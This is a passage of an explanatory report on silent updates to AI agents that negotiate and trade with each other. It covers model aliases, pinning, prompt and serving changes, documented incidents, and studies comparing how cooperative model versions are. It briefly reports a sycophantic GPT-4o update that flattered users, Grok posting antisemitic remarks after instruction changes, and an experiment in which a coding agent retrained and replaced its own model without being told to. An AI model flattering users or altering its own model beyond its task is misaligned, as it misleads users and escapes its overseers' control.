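# Silent Model Updates Among AI Agents That Deal With Each Other

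## What a silent update is and whom it affects

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to work towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with tools such as a database or an order form, and reading the result. Companies have begun to let agents buy, sell and negotiate for them. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). An agent's language model, its instructions or the systems that run the model can change at any time. A silent update is any such change that alters the agent's behaviour and that nobody discloses with a version and a date. It affects everyone who deals with the agent afterwards, because the agent behaves differently under the same name.

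Suppose a buyer's agent reorders machine parts every Monday from a supplier's agent. After some months, the two have a routine. The buyer's agent sends a forecast for the coming month with each order, and the supplier's agent holds stock against the forecast and quotes a price close to the previous week's. Between two orders, the company that serves the supplier's language model replaces it with a newer one. The next Monday, an agent with the same name answers from the same address, with access to the same order history, but it opens with a higher price and holds no stock. No one at the supplier decided on this change, and the buyer was not told about it.

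The case is hypothetical and slightly ahead of current practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers. The framework calls a version with agents on both sides a near-term extension of a working system.

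### What an agent consists of, and who controls it

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that repeatedly turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as input. The scaffold gives the model its tools and its memory. Most agents also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation starts.

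Two companies are behind the supplier's agent. The provider trains or serves the model, and the deployer, here the supplier itself, builds the agent on that model and runs it. To the buyer, the supplier and its agent together are the counterparty, or "co-player" in game theory. The buyer is likewise a deployer with its own provider.

| Part | In the supplier's agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
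| Model | The trained weights that produce each reply | Provider |
| Serving set-up | Request routing, safety filters, sampling | Provider, or a company that hosts the model |
| System prompt | Pricing rules, tone, limits on discounts | Deployer |
| Tools | Stock database, order system | Deployer, and whoever runs the tool |
| Memory | Notes on each customer and past deals | The agent as it works, and the deployer |
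| Harness | The loop, and the points where a person must approve | Deployer, or a provider that hosts it |

The last row has been changing. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2026 the company began to offer an Agents API in which it runs the harness and handles "context compaction", which means shortening a long history to fit what the model can read at once. A supplier that builds on this service gives OpenAI control over the harness and compaction as well as the model.

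None of the three parties can see the whole system. The provider has the model and its traffic, but no particular reason to know that somebody's weekly parts order depends on either. The supplier can read its own prompt, its logs and the name of the model it calls, but it cannot inspect the weights or router of a closed commercial model.

The buyer has the least information, since it usually sees only messages and actions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) splits each agent's reply into a public part, with an offer or an answer and a short message, and a private part, with the agent's reasoning and its belief about the other side. The supplier agent starts with only a prior probability that the buyer's demand is high, and has to infer the rest from how the buyer behaves.

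Language models are fairly good at this sort of inference. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that negotiating agents often identify the other side's priorities correctly from the conversation, but then fail to use this knowledge to get better deals. So the buyer's agent may well have formed an accurate picture of its supplier over the months, but that picture describes the old model. Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition "cross-organisational opacity", meaning that a deployer cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of the counterparty's agent, and each organisation keeps its logs to itself.

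### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives two slightly different definitions of a silent update. The broad one covers any change to a deployed system that materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. Under the stricter one, which the paper uses for scoring, a change is silent unless a disclosure ties it to a specific named version and an effective date. The paper also sorts the changes into layers.

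A **model-layer** update changes the weights. A provider may train the model further, distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or quantize it (store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run). The overnight swap at the supplier is an example of a model-layer update.

**System-layer updates** leave the model's weights unchanged but alter something around them: the system prompt, a safety classifier, the documents the agent can retrieve, its tools, the routing of requests or the amount of computation allowed for each answer. If the provider tightens a safety classifier and the supplier's agent begins to refuse orders for an industrial solvent, Abraham and Bucknall would count the change as a silent update unless someone disclosed it. The deployer can also cause one by adding a line about protecting margins to the system prompt.

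At the surface layer, the same model name behaves differently through different interfaces, or one model replaces another mid-session. The supplier's staff might approve a model after testing it in a chat window, while their agent calls the API and gets a different configuration.

How exposed the supplier is at the model layer depends on whether its agent calls a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a new snapshot at any time. Pinning means calling a snapshot instead of an alias, so that the agent's model does not change.

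For example, OpenAI updated its alias `chat-latest` on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. The log entries give the dates but not the new version's name or what changed, so they fall short of disclosure on the stricter definition. OpenAI does warn developers off the alias in the same entries by recommending other models for production use. Developers cannot always tell an alias from a snapshot by its name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains, under the heading of a common misconception, that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot.

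The Wednesday swap would not have happened if the supplier had pinned its model. Pinning does not prevent changes to the system layer, though. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model identifier but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and it acknowledges that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

Abraham and Bucknall's definition is hard to apply to trade between agents. The Chinese company DeepSeek put ten successive releases behind the name `deepseek-chat` in nineteen months and published notes on them. A developer who read the notes could keep track of the changes. But the buyer in the example does not know whose model the supplier runs, so it would not know which company's notes to read. Between agents, disclosure matters only if it reaches the counterparty, which is a harder standard to meet than public disclosure.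 Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard applies the easier standard, rating providers on their public documentation.

### Reciprocity and convention

Why should the buyer care, if the new model is as competent as the old? Part of the answer lies in a standard problem from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the version that *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses to test language models, the payoffs are these:

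| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

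The parts trade roughly follows this pattern. The buyer cooperates by sending an honest forecast, but could gain priority by inflating it. The supplier cooperates by holding stock, but could gain by selling it to someone who offers more. The match is inexact because in real orders the two sides act in turn, can cooperate partially, and can misread each other's messages.

Repetition makes cooperation worth keeping up because it allows reciprocity, where each player's cooperation depends on whether the other cooperated. The best-known form is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good. It is harsher than tit-for-tat, which returns to cooperation after the other player does. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. A player who always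 defects against tit-for-tat earns 14, with 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, and would earn the same against grim trigger.

How a new model plays such a game therefore matters to its partners, and models differ in how they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences both between providers and between generations of models.

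Much of a working relationship involves no temptation. If the buyer's agent writes "12" and both agents take it to mean twelve boxes, they are following a convention, a shared way of acting that works because each side expects the other to follow it. Neither side would gain by departing from it alone. The two may still have preferred different conventions at first, as in the game "Bach or Stravinsky", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets beside the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. Agents do form conventions in practice. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a long-running experiment in which agents wrote down conventions for dealing with outside agents and revised them after running into friction.

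A convention is weaker than an interaction protocol, which sets out in writing the form and meaning of messages and commitments. Incidental behaviour, a regularity that nobody promised but others come to rely on, is weaker still. For example, the supplier's agent may always have answered within the hour, so the buyer's agent now leaves its orders until late on Monday. If the new model reads "12" as twelve single parts, or takes a day to reply, tit-for-tat doesn't help, because nobody has defected.

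### Replacement compared with learning

Partners also change for ordinary reasons. A supplier may learn that a customer's forecasts run high, or may decide to end an old discount. Co-player drift is any change over time in how a counterparty acts in the same situations. A silent update is one of several causes.

In game theory terms, an update replaces the partner's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action given the situation and the history. A partner that learns usually changes its policy gradually and in response to events, including the other side's moves. Reciprocity works because of this responsiveness, since punishing a defection gives the partner a reason to stop. The supplier's new model arrived all at once, from a third party, for reasons unrelated to the buyer. Nothing the buyer's agent did caused the change, and no threat from it could have prevented it. The new policy may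 or may not respond to punishment, and the supplier's old record is a poor guide to whether it will.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulated year of shopkeeping for AI agents, shows how much a buyer can learn when its suppliers' price floors don't change. One supplier opens at ¥149.81 for an item and has a hidden floor of ¥101.27. Because an honest supplier never sells below its floor, the lowest price the agent has paid is an upper bound on that floor, and each better deal tightens the bound. This inference works because the benchmark fixes the floor for the whole year. To do so, it had to set prices outside the language model, since a supplier played entirely by a language model quotes different prices from run to run and can be talked into concessions. That variation also makes a single odd quote weak evidence of an update. Suppliers in the benchmark do disappear without warning, but the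 agent can see that they have gone.

After a silent update, the supplier is still there and very likely still has its memory. The new model reads the old one's notes and can refer to last month's delivery as if it had arranged the delivery itself. A person who takes over a colleague's accounts does much the same, but in that case the customers generally learn that they have a new contact.

Experiments on cooperation have mostly studied simpler cases. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) ran one condition in which the agent was told that it faced the same player in every round, and another in which it was told that the opponent would change. The study did not test a silent update, in which the experimenter would replace the player after telling the agent it would stay the same. Providers' own records show directly that models change under a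 fixed name, but the effect of such a change on two agents already dealing with each other is still largely a matter of inference.

The supplier may know no more about an update than the buyer does, and may tell the buyer in good faith that nothing has changed. If the supplier's agent calls an alias, the supplier learns of the swap only by reading the provider's log, which may not list changes to the serving set-up. The agent's results may not reveal the change either. In December 2025 Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a week-long office marketplace in which its Claude models represented both buyers and sellers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, among the 69 employees who took part, those with stronger models got better prices, and those with weaker models did not notice that they were losing out. The project compared models side by side and did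 not test an update, but it suggests that an agent's owner can tell little from the deals alone.

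## How a deployed agent changes without notice

The parts supplier is a made-up example, but providers' change logs and incident reports document many real changes. Most documented incidents concern users and developers rather than counterparties. None of the accounts below includes a report from an agent or company on the other side of a deal, so any effect on a counterparty has to be inferred.

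### An alias moves to a new model

The best-documented alias is `deepseek-chat`. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under that name, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025. DeepSeek's *Change Log* dates each of them and lists an eleventh in April 2026, three months before the company withdrew the alias.

| Date of switch | Version behind `deepseek-chat` | Days in place | Change that DeepSeek reported |
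|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 | Follows instructions better, more valid JSON |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 | Better reasoning and role-play |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | 96 | Merger with the separate coding model |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 | Better mathematics, coding and writing |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | 88 | New model, same API |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 | More accurate tool calls, new writing style |
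| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | 32 | One model with and without visible reasoning |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 | Version name only |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | 144 | Version name only |
| 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash | 91 | Temporary target until retirement |

A buyer who ordered every Monday from an agent on this alias could have dealt with V3.1 on 15 September 2025, V3.1-Terminus on the 22nd and V3.2-Exp on the 29th.

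Some of the reported changes matter more to a trading partner than the benchmark scores published with them. DeepSeek's May 2024 release raised the share of replies that were valid JSON, a format programs use to exchange structured data, from 78% to 85% in the company's own tests. It also made the model follow its system prompt more closely. A supplier's agent could therefore have suddenly started following an old instruction about discounts more strictly, even though the supplier had not changed it.

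In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Critics objected that the comparison partly measured format, because the newer versions put extra markup around their code and the test then counted the code as failing to run. That is a fair objection to a claim that the models lost ability, but it has less force when another program has to read the output, since markup that a person would ignore can stop an order from going through.

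Developers could follow DeepSeek's model switches, but not always in advance. DeepSeek's e-mail to developers, *Important Update* (2025), described the move to V3.1 as complete on 22 August, a day after the date in the log. Developers who relied on the e-mail learned of the new model after their agents were already running on it.

The model behind a name can also change when the name includes a version number. DeepSeek put three models behind the name `deepseek-v4-flash` in under five months. It introduced the first in April 2026. On 31 July it replaced that with a retrained model, which had the same architecture and size but new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and pointed the name at V4.1 Flash. Other companies also redirect model names. Google documents an alias that always points to its latest stable Gemini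 model, and Groq, which hosts other developers' models, automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones, as Abraham and Bucknall report.

OpenAI disclosed much less about its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which also replaced the weights under an existing name, this time in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

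Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. After the launch, many users complained (VentureBeat, 2025). Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

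Within a week, users got the old model, the new model and the new model with a patched prompt, all under the same name. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the difference to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes had included too little information. A model that tends to agree with whoever is writing to it might also give in more easily when negotiating, but nobody measured that, and OpenAI's account is about people chatting with ChatGPT rather than agents negotiating.

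### Someone edits the instructions

Editing a system prompt can change an agent just as abruptly, without any training. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours and shared screenshots. In a statement that VentureBeat quotes at length, xAI said that someone had bypassed its code review and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. The statement did not identify the person or say when the change was removed. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub from then on, tighten its reviews and staff a monitoring team around the clock.

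The first of those promises proved inadequate within two months. On 7 July 2025 an update to other code in the system brought back a set of old instructions, and Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. It then tested the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible, and gave its explanation late that Friday.

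One of those lines told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. The programmer Simon Willison found that another of the lines xAI blamed did not appear in the company's published prompt history. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to an instruction that xAI had added openly over the 4 July weekend, which told the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If xAI's account is right, an outsider who relied on the published prompts would have found a plausible cause and missed the lines xAI blamed.

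An instruction about tone changes how an agent responds to what other agents do. A fixed set of test questions in neutral language could easily miss this change.

Anthropic had a less dramatic but more complicated case in the spring of 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes to the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, but not the API.

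On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, meaning how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. It explained this to users in a dialog box, and reversed it on 7 April after they complained. On 26 March it shipped a change to save money when someone resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but broader evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and it removed the line on 20 April.

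Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could confirm them. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline.

The caching bug would probably have been the strangest of the three for a counterparty to encounter. Suppose a supplier's agent makes an offer, waits two hours for a manager to approve the next step, and then resumes. It would still have the messages, including its own offer, but would keep losing its reasons for making it. The buyer would see an agent that remembers the deal but argues about it inconsistently.

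### Filters, routers and faults in serving

A request can also go to a different model from the one specified. When a sensitive-content filter flags a request to Anthropic's Fable 5, the system passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the site MarkTechPost. Anthropic notifies the user, and the response identifies the model that produced it.

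Anthropic discloses this switch to the caller, which in the parts trade is the supplier. If an order for an industrial solvent tripped the filter, the weaker model could write one message to the buyer in the middle of a negotiation that the stronger model otherwise conducted. The buyer would learn of the switch only if the supplier's agent passed the notice on.

Faults in serving are harder to trace, because nobody intends them. In 2025 two bugs lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and more of them from 29 August. The second affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

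Anthropic said detailed reports from its community helped it find and isolate the bugs. It published these dates on 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, and closed the incident on 17 September with a technical post-mortem. The incident affected the API as well as Anthropic's own applications, so agents built by other companies were exposed.

If a fault affects a small share of requests, a counterparty would get replies of the usual quality to most of its messages and worse replies to a few. This doesn't look like a model replacement, and it is hard to tell from the ordinary variation between runs.

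### One name at several hosts

Many companies use models through a host, a business that runs models made by others. An agent's supplier may therefore test a model on one company's service and run the agent on another's, under what looks like the same model name. Abraham and Bucknall found differences between hosts and original providers in the retirement dates, filters and numerical precision of the same models.

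Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. For Cohere's `command-r-03-2024`, the gap was 338 days. Two suppliers who chose the same model on the same day could have to replace it most of a year apart if they bought it from different services.

The second difference, which affects behaviour from the first message, is that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. An agent that moves from OpenAI's API to Azure keeps its model but may start refusing requests, even though its supplier might think of the move as a billing change.

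Precision is the least visible of the three. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model `gpt-oss-120b` in MXFP4, a compact number format. Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. Of the seven hosts in the comparison, only Together AI disclosed such settings for each model. 商傳媒 reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, includes reduced-precision versions by default unless the customer opts out.

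A supplier that knows the exact name of its model may still not know the numerical precision at which it runs. Lower precision can change some answers and leave most the same. The comparison covered documentation, not behaviour in deals, so it does not establish that Groq's copy behaves differently from Together's.

### Retirement, and changes that the deployer makes

Providers eventually stop serving old models, and then every deployer has to move. Whether the old name then fails or redirects to a newer model greatly affects who finds out. In OpenAI's *Deprecations*, "shut down" means that a model is no longer accessible, so calls to it fail and the deployer has to choose a successor. DeepSeek has done both. It redirected `deepseek-v4-flash` to the newer model, whereas `deepseek-chat` stopped working at 15:59 UTC on 24 July 2026, according to the reference page *DeepSeek Chat (legacy alias)*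 (2026).

Redirection spares the deployer an outage, but an outage would have alerted the deployer, and perhaps the counterparty, that something had changed. When an agent stops answering for a morning, the buyer is inconvenienced but knows to ask why.

DeepSeek nearly redirected a more expensive model as well. On 10 September 2026, The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to send all calls for V4 Pro to the smaller V4.1 Flash from 14 September. Without changing their code, customers would have paid less and received a model they had not chosen. Users objected, and DeepSeek announced that it would keep V4 Pro available at the existing price. The model's paying customers were able to object, but the companies that dealt with their agents had no part in it.

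Hosts also retire models. GitHub (2025) withdrew DeepSeek-V3 from its model service on 11 April 2025 and told users to move to V3-0324. Although GitHub had given the two versions separate names, its users lost the old one within three weeks of DeepSeek's own switch.

Deployers also change models by choice, to save money or get better results. There is little public evidence of this, because a company has little reason to announce which model answers its suppliers. The clearest sign that such changes are routine is the market for tools that automate them. The coding company Cursor makes a router that picks a model for each query based on its context, complexity and subject, and early customers cut their costs by 30% to 50%, according to 商傳媒. An agent behind such a router has no single model to disclose. It may answer a simple stock query with a cheap model and a disputed invoice with an expensive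 one, so the buyer would be dealing with both from the start.

An agent's model can also be changed without a person deciding to change it. In controlled experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and its own future instances, though nobody had told it to.

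### What pinning stops and what it leaves open

An agent most commonly changes without notice when the provider points an alias to a different snapshot. Developers can prevent this by pinning a snapshot, but only where the provider offers that option. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined use versioned or dated names, but only five document a name that developers can pin, and only two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to.

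Pinning a model would not have prevented most of the other incidents. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 affected requests for specific named models, so fixing the name gave no protection. The Claude Code changes were in the harness and its settings. Anthropic ships that software in numbered releases, so a deployer could presumably pin it too, but a deployer who had pinned a release from the first days of April would have kept the caching bug after it was fixed for everyone else.

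FINOS, the finance industry's open-source foundation, includes *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift* in its catalogue of threats to multi-agent systems. The entry pairs pinning with continuous monitoring, feedback from staff, and acceptance tests that a company repeats after any material change. These controls seem right for the company that runs the agent, but only that company can apply them. The buyer cannot pin the supplier's model, and cannot tell from the messages whether the supplier has pinned it.

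Pinning a snapshot works only until the provider retires it. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove a group of older audio, realtime and transcription models, including named snapshots, from its API on 20 January 2027. A supplier that has used one snapshot for two years then has to skip several releases at once. Its partners have dealt with a more consistent agent in the meantime, but they may face a larger change when it switches than any single alias update would have caused.

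## How much cooperation differs between model versions

An update matters to a counterparty only if the new version treats it differently than the old one did. Most evidence on this is indirect. Researchers give named models the same games or tasks and compare the results. The difference between an older and a newer model's results indicates what an update from one to the other might do.

The largest such comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University published in April 2026. He tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from experimental economics, in 51,906 trials. Most trials lasted ten rounds. The prompt explained the payoffs in words, listed both players' previous choices and gave the total number of rounds. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so a model could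 not identify the cooperative one by name.

The models were about equally skilled but cooperated at very different rates. In games where both players gain by making matching choices, their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6% of the mean. For strategic depth, which includes tasks such as guessing what other players will guess, the standard deviation was 11% of the mean. In the ten games where a player's own gain conflicts with the joint gain, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites.

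Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, which overstates it because the two models at the extremes, GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6, faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was one of sixteen models, mostly cheap ones, that played each other, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 56.8% among the sixteen, and from 23.0% to 71.5% among the nine, a threefold difference within that second group.

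Opponents matter this much because most of the sixteen models reciprocate. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 32 percentage points less often than Opus 4.6, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative. But the move Opus was responding to was cooperative 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus, and had cooperated after each kind of move as often as it actually did, the gap would have been about 17 points. This estimate is rough because a model's own moves influence what its opponents do.

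### From one version to the next

Comparisons between successive versions that faced the same kinds of opponent bear most directly on updates. Each row below pairs a model with the next one from its line in Affonso's study. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated in the round after its partner cooperated and in the round after its partner defected.

| Change of version | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
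|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-4.1 Mini | 50.3% to 38.5% | 67.2% to 62.9% | 18.3% to 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 38.5% to 6.3% | 62.9% to 10.5% | 5.6% to 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5 Nano | 15.1% to 1.5% | 35.0% to 2.1% | 5.9% to 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | 8.3% to 28.5% | 12.5% to 54.0% | 6.1% to 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash | 28.5% to 56.8% | 54.0% to 83.6% | 11.1% to 0.3% |
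| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.3 | 53.7% to 23.0% | 72.2% to 34.0% | 1.5% to 1.8% |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 | 23.0% to 48.4% | 34.0% to 64.8% | 1.8% to 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 56.2% to 35.7% | 77.5% to 62.8% | 2.8% to 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 69.0% to 70.9% | 88.7% to 91.7% | 8.8% to 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 70.4% to 71.5% | 90.4% to 92.8% | 4.1% to 4.5% |

Among the small models, OpenAI's cooperated less with each generation and Google's cooperated more. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3%, an eightfold drop. Affonso describes the OpenAI decline as 33-fold, but he compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller size class. He also writes that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but by his own numbers defection less than doubled, from 49.7% to 93.7%.

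Cooperation did not decline steadily across OpenAI's larger models. Affonso attributes GPT-5.4's cooperation rate of 48.4% to its size, on the theory that larger models within a generation cooperate more. But GPT-5.3, which he also classes as a frontier model, cooperated less than half as often. Because most of the OpenAI models in the series are small, the study cannot separate the effects of generation and size.

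The changes from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro are probably the most informative about silent updates, because a developer would expect little change from such a small step in version number. Cooperation rose by 25 points in one case and fell by 20 in the other, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. The abstract mentions only a rise for Google. Cooperation by Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models changed by less than two points.

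These numbers come from few trials, between 56 and 90 of the cooperation games for each frontier model. The schedule was identical for every model, so the unequal counts mean that the models did not complete quite the same set of games and opponents. Even if the missing trials had gone in the least favourable way, either gap would shrink by only about five points, and the GPT and Gemini changes would remain. Affonso also ran every model without a system prompt. He had planned to test cover stories and assigned goals but did not run those conditions at scale.

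Affonso concludes that the provider predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation does. This may be true on average, but cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. A buyer who knew only that its supplier's agent used a model from one of these companies would therefore know little about how the agent would behave.

### Differences that an average hides

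Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at nearly the same rates through the first nine rounds, starting at 100% and falling to about 60%. In the tenth round, Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 32.2% while Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 58.9%, a difference that isn't apparent in the table.

In the last round, a player can defect without the other player being able to punish it later. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% in round nine to zero in round ten, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both still cooperated in about 56% of final rounds. Affonso interprets this to mean that cooperation works as an end in itself for Anthropic's frontier models, though he grants that they may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. Neither explanation fits Sonnet 4.5 very well.

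Affonso also sorts the models by how they respond to a partner's last move. He calls most Claude models "strict reciprocators", which return cooperation and occasionally cooperate after a defection, and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", which almost never do. The difference is small for the frontier models. Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 1.5% of defections, which meets the paper's threshold for a grudge-holder, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

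The rates after cooperation are much more reliable, since each comes from more than 400 rounds. GPT-5.3 cooperated about a third of the time after its partner did, and GPT-5.4 about two thirds. The two models would have treated a partner that always cooperated quite differently.

### The same models in other tests

These rates may not carry over to a different set-up. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that when a model picks every move, it sometimes misses simple patterns, such as an opponent copying it. A low rate of cooperation may therefore partly reflect a failure to read the history. They instead have a model write a whole strategy in words and then turn it into code.

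*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used this method to compare newer models with older ones. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. The strategies played prisoner's dilemmas of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then ran 500 simulations of a population of twelve agents, in which attitudes with higher scores tended to spread until one had taken over.

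When runs started with four agents of each attitude, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier study. The cooperative attitude took over in 49% of runs for both models. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a sign that Anthropic's models keep their disposition across generations.

His results under harder conditions fit that conclusion less well. The two versions matched when the population was balanced and no moves flipped by accident, but when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression won 12% of runs with the newer model's strategies and 36% with the older model's. When each move also had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, the order reversed, with aggression winning 60% of runs for the newer model and 41% for the older. The older model's numbers probably come from only 100 runs, but differences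 this large are unlikely to be chance.

OpenAI's results also differ between studies. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models that Zúñiga Bolívar tested, while the small OpenAI models of the previous year were the least cooperative in Affonso's study. One explanation is that OpenAI's later small models differ from GPT-5 Mini. Another is that the method measures how well a model can design a cooperative strategy when asked to, rather than whether it would choose to cooperate without being asked.

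The method also shows that models respond differently to the same instruction. Willis and colleagues asked three current small models for "collective" and "selfish" strategies in games with many players. In all three games, the two kinds of strategy differed less for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite than for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini. If a deployer tells its agent to put the joint outcome first, the effect will depend on the agent's model.

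The same model can cooperate at very different rates in different studies. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the first round of Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated 12.8% of the time, even though nine more rounds were to follow, which should have encouraged cooperation. The two studies used different wording and Affonso included other games, but the gap is bigger than almost any between versions. Comparing versions within a single study is safer because they all get the same prompts.

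### Reasoning and cooperation

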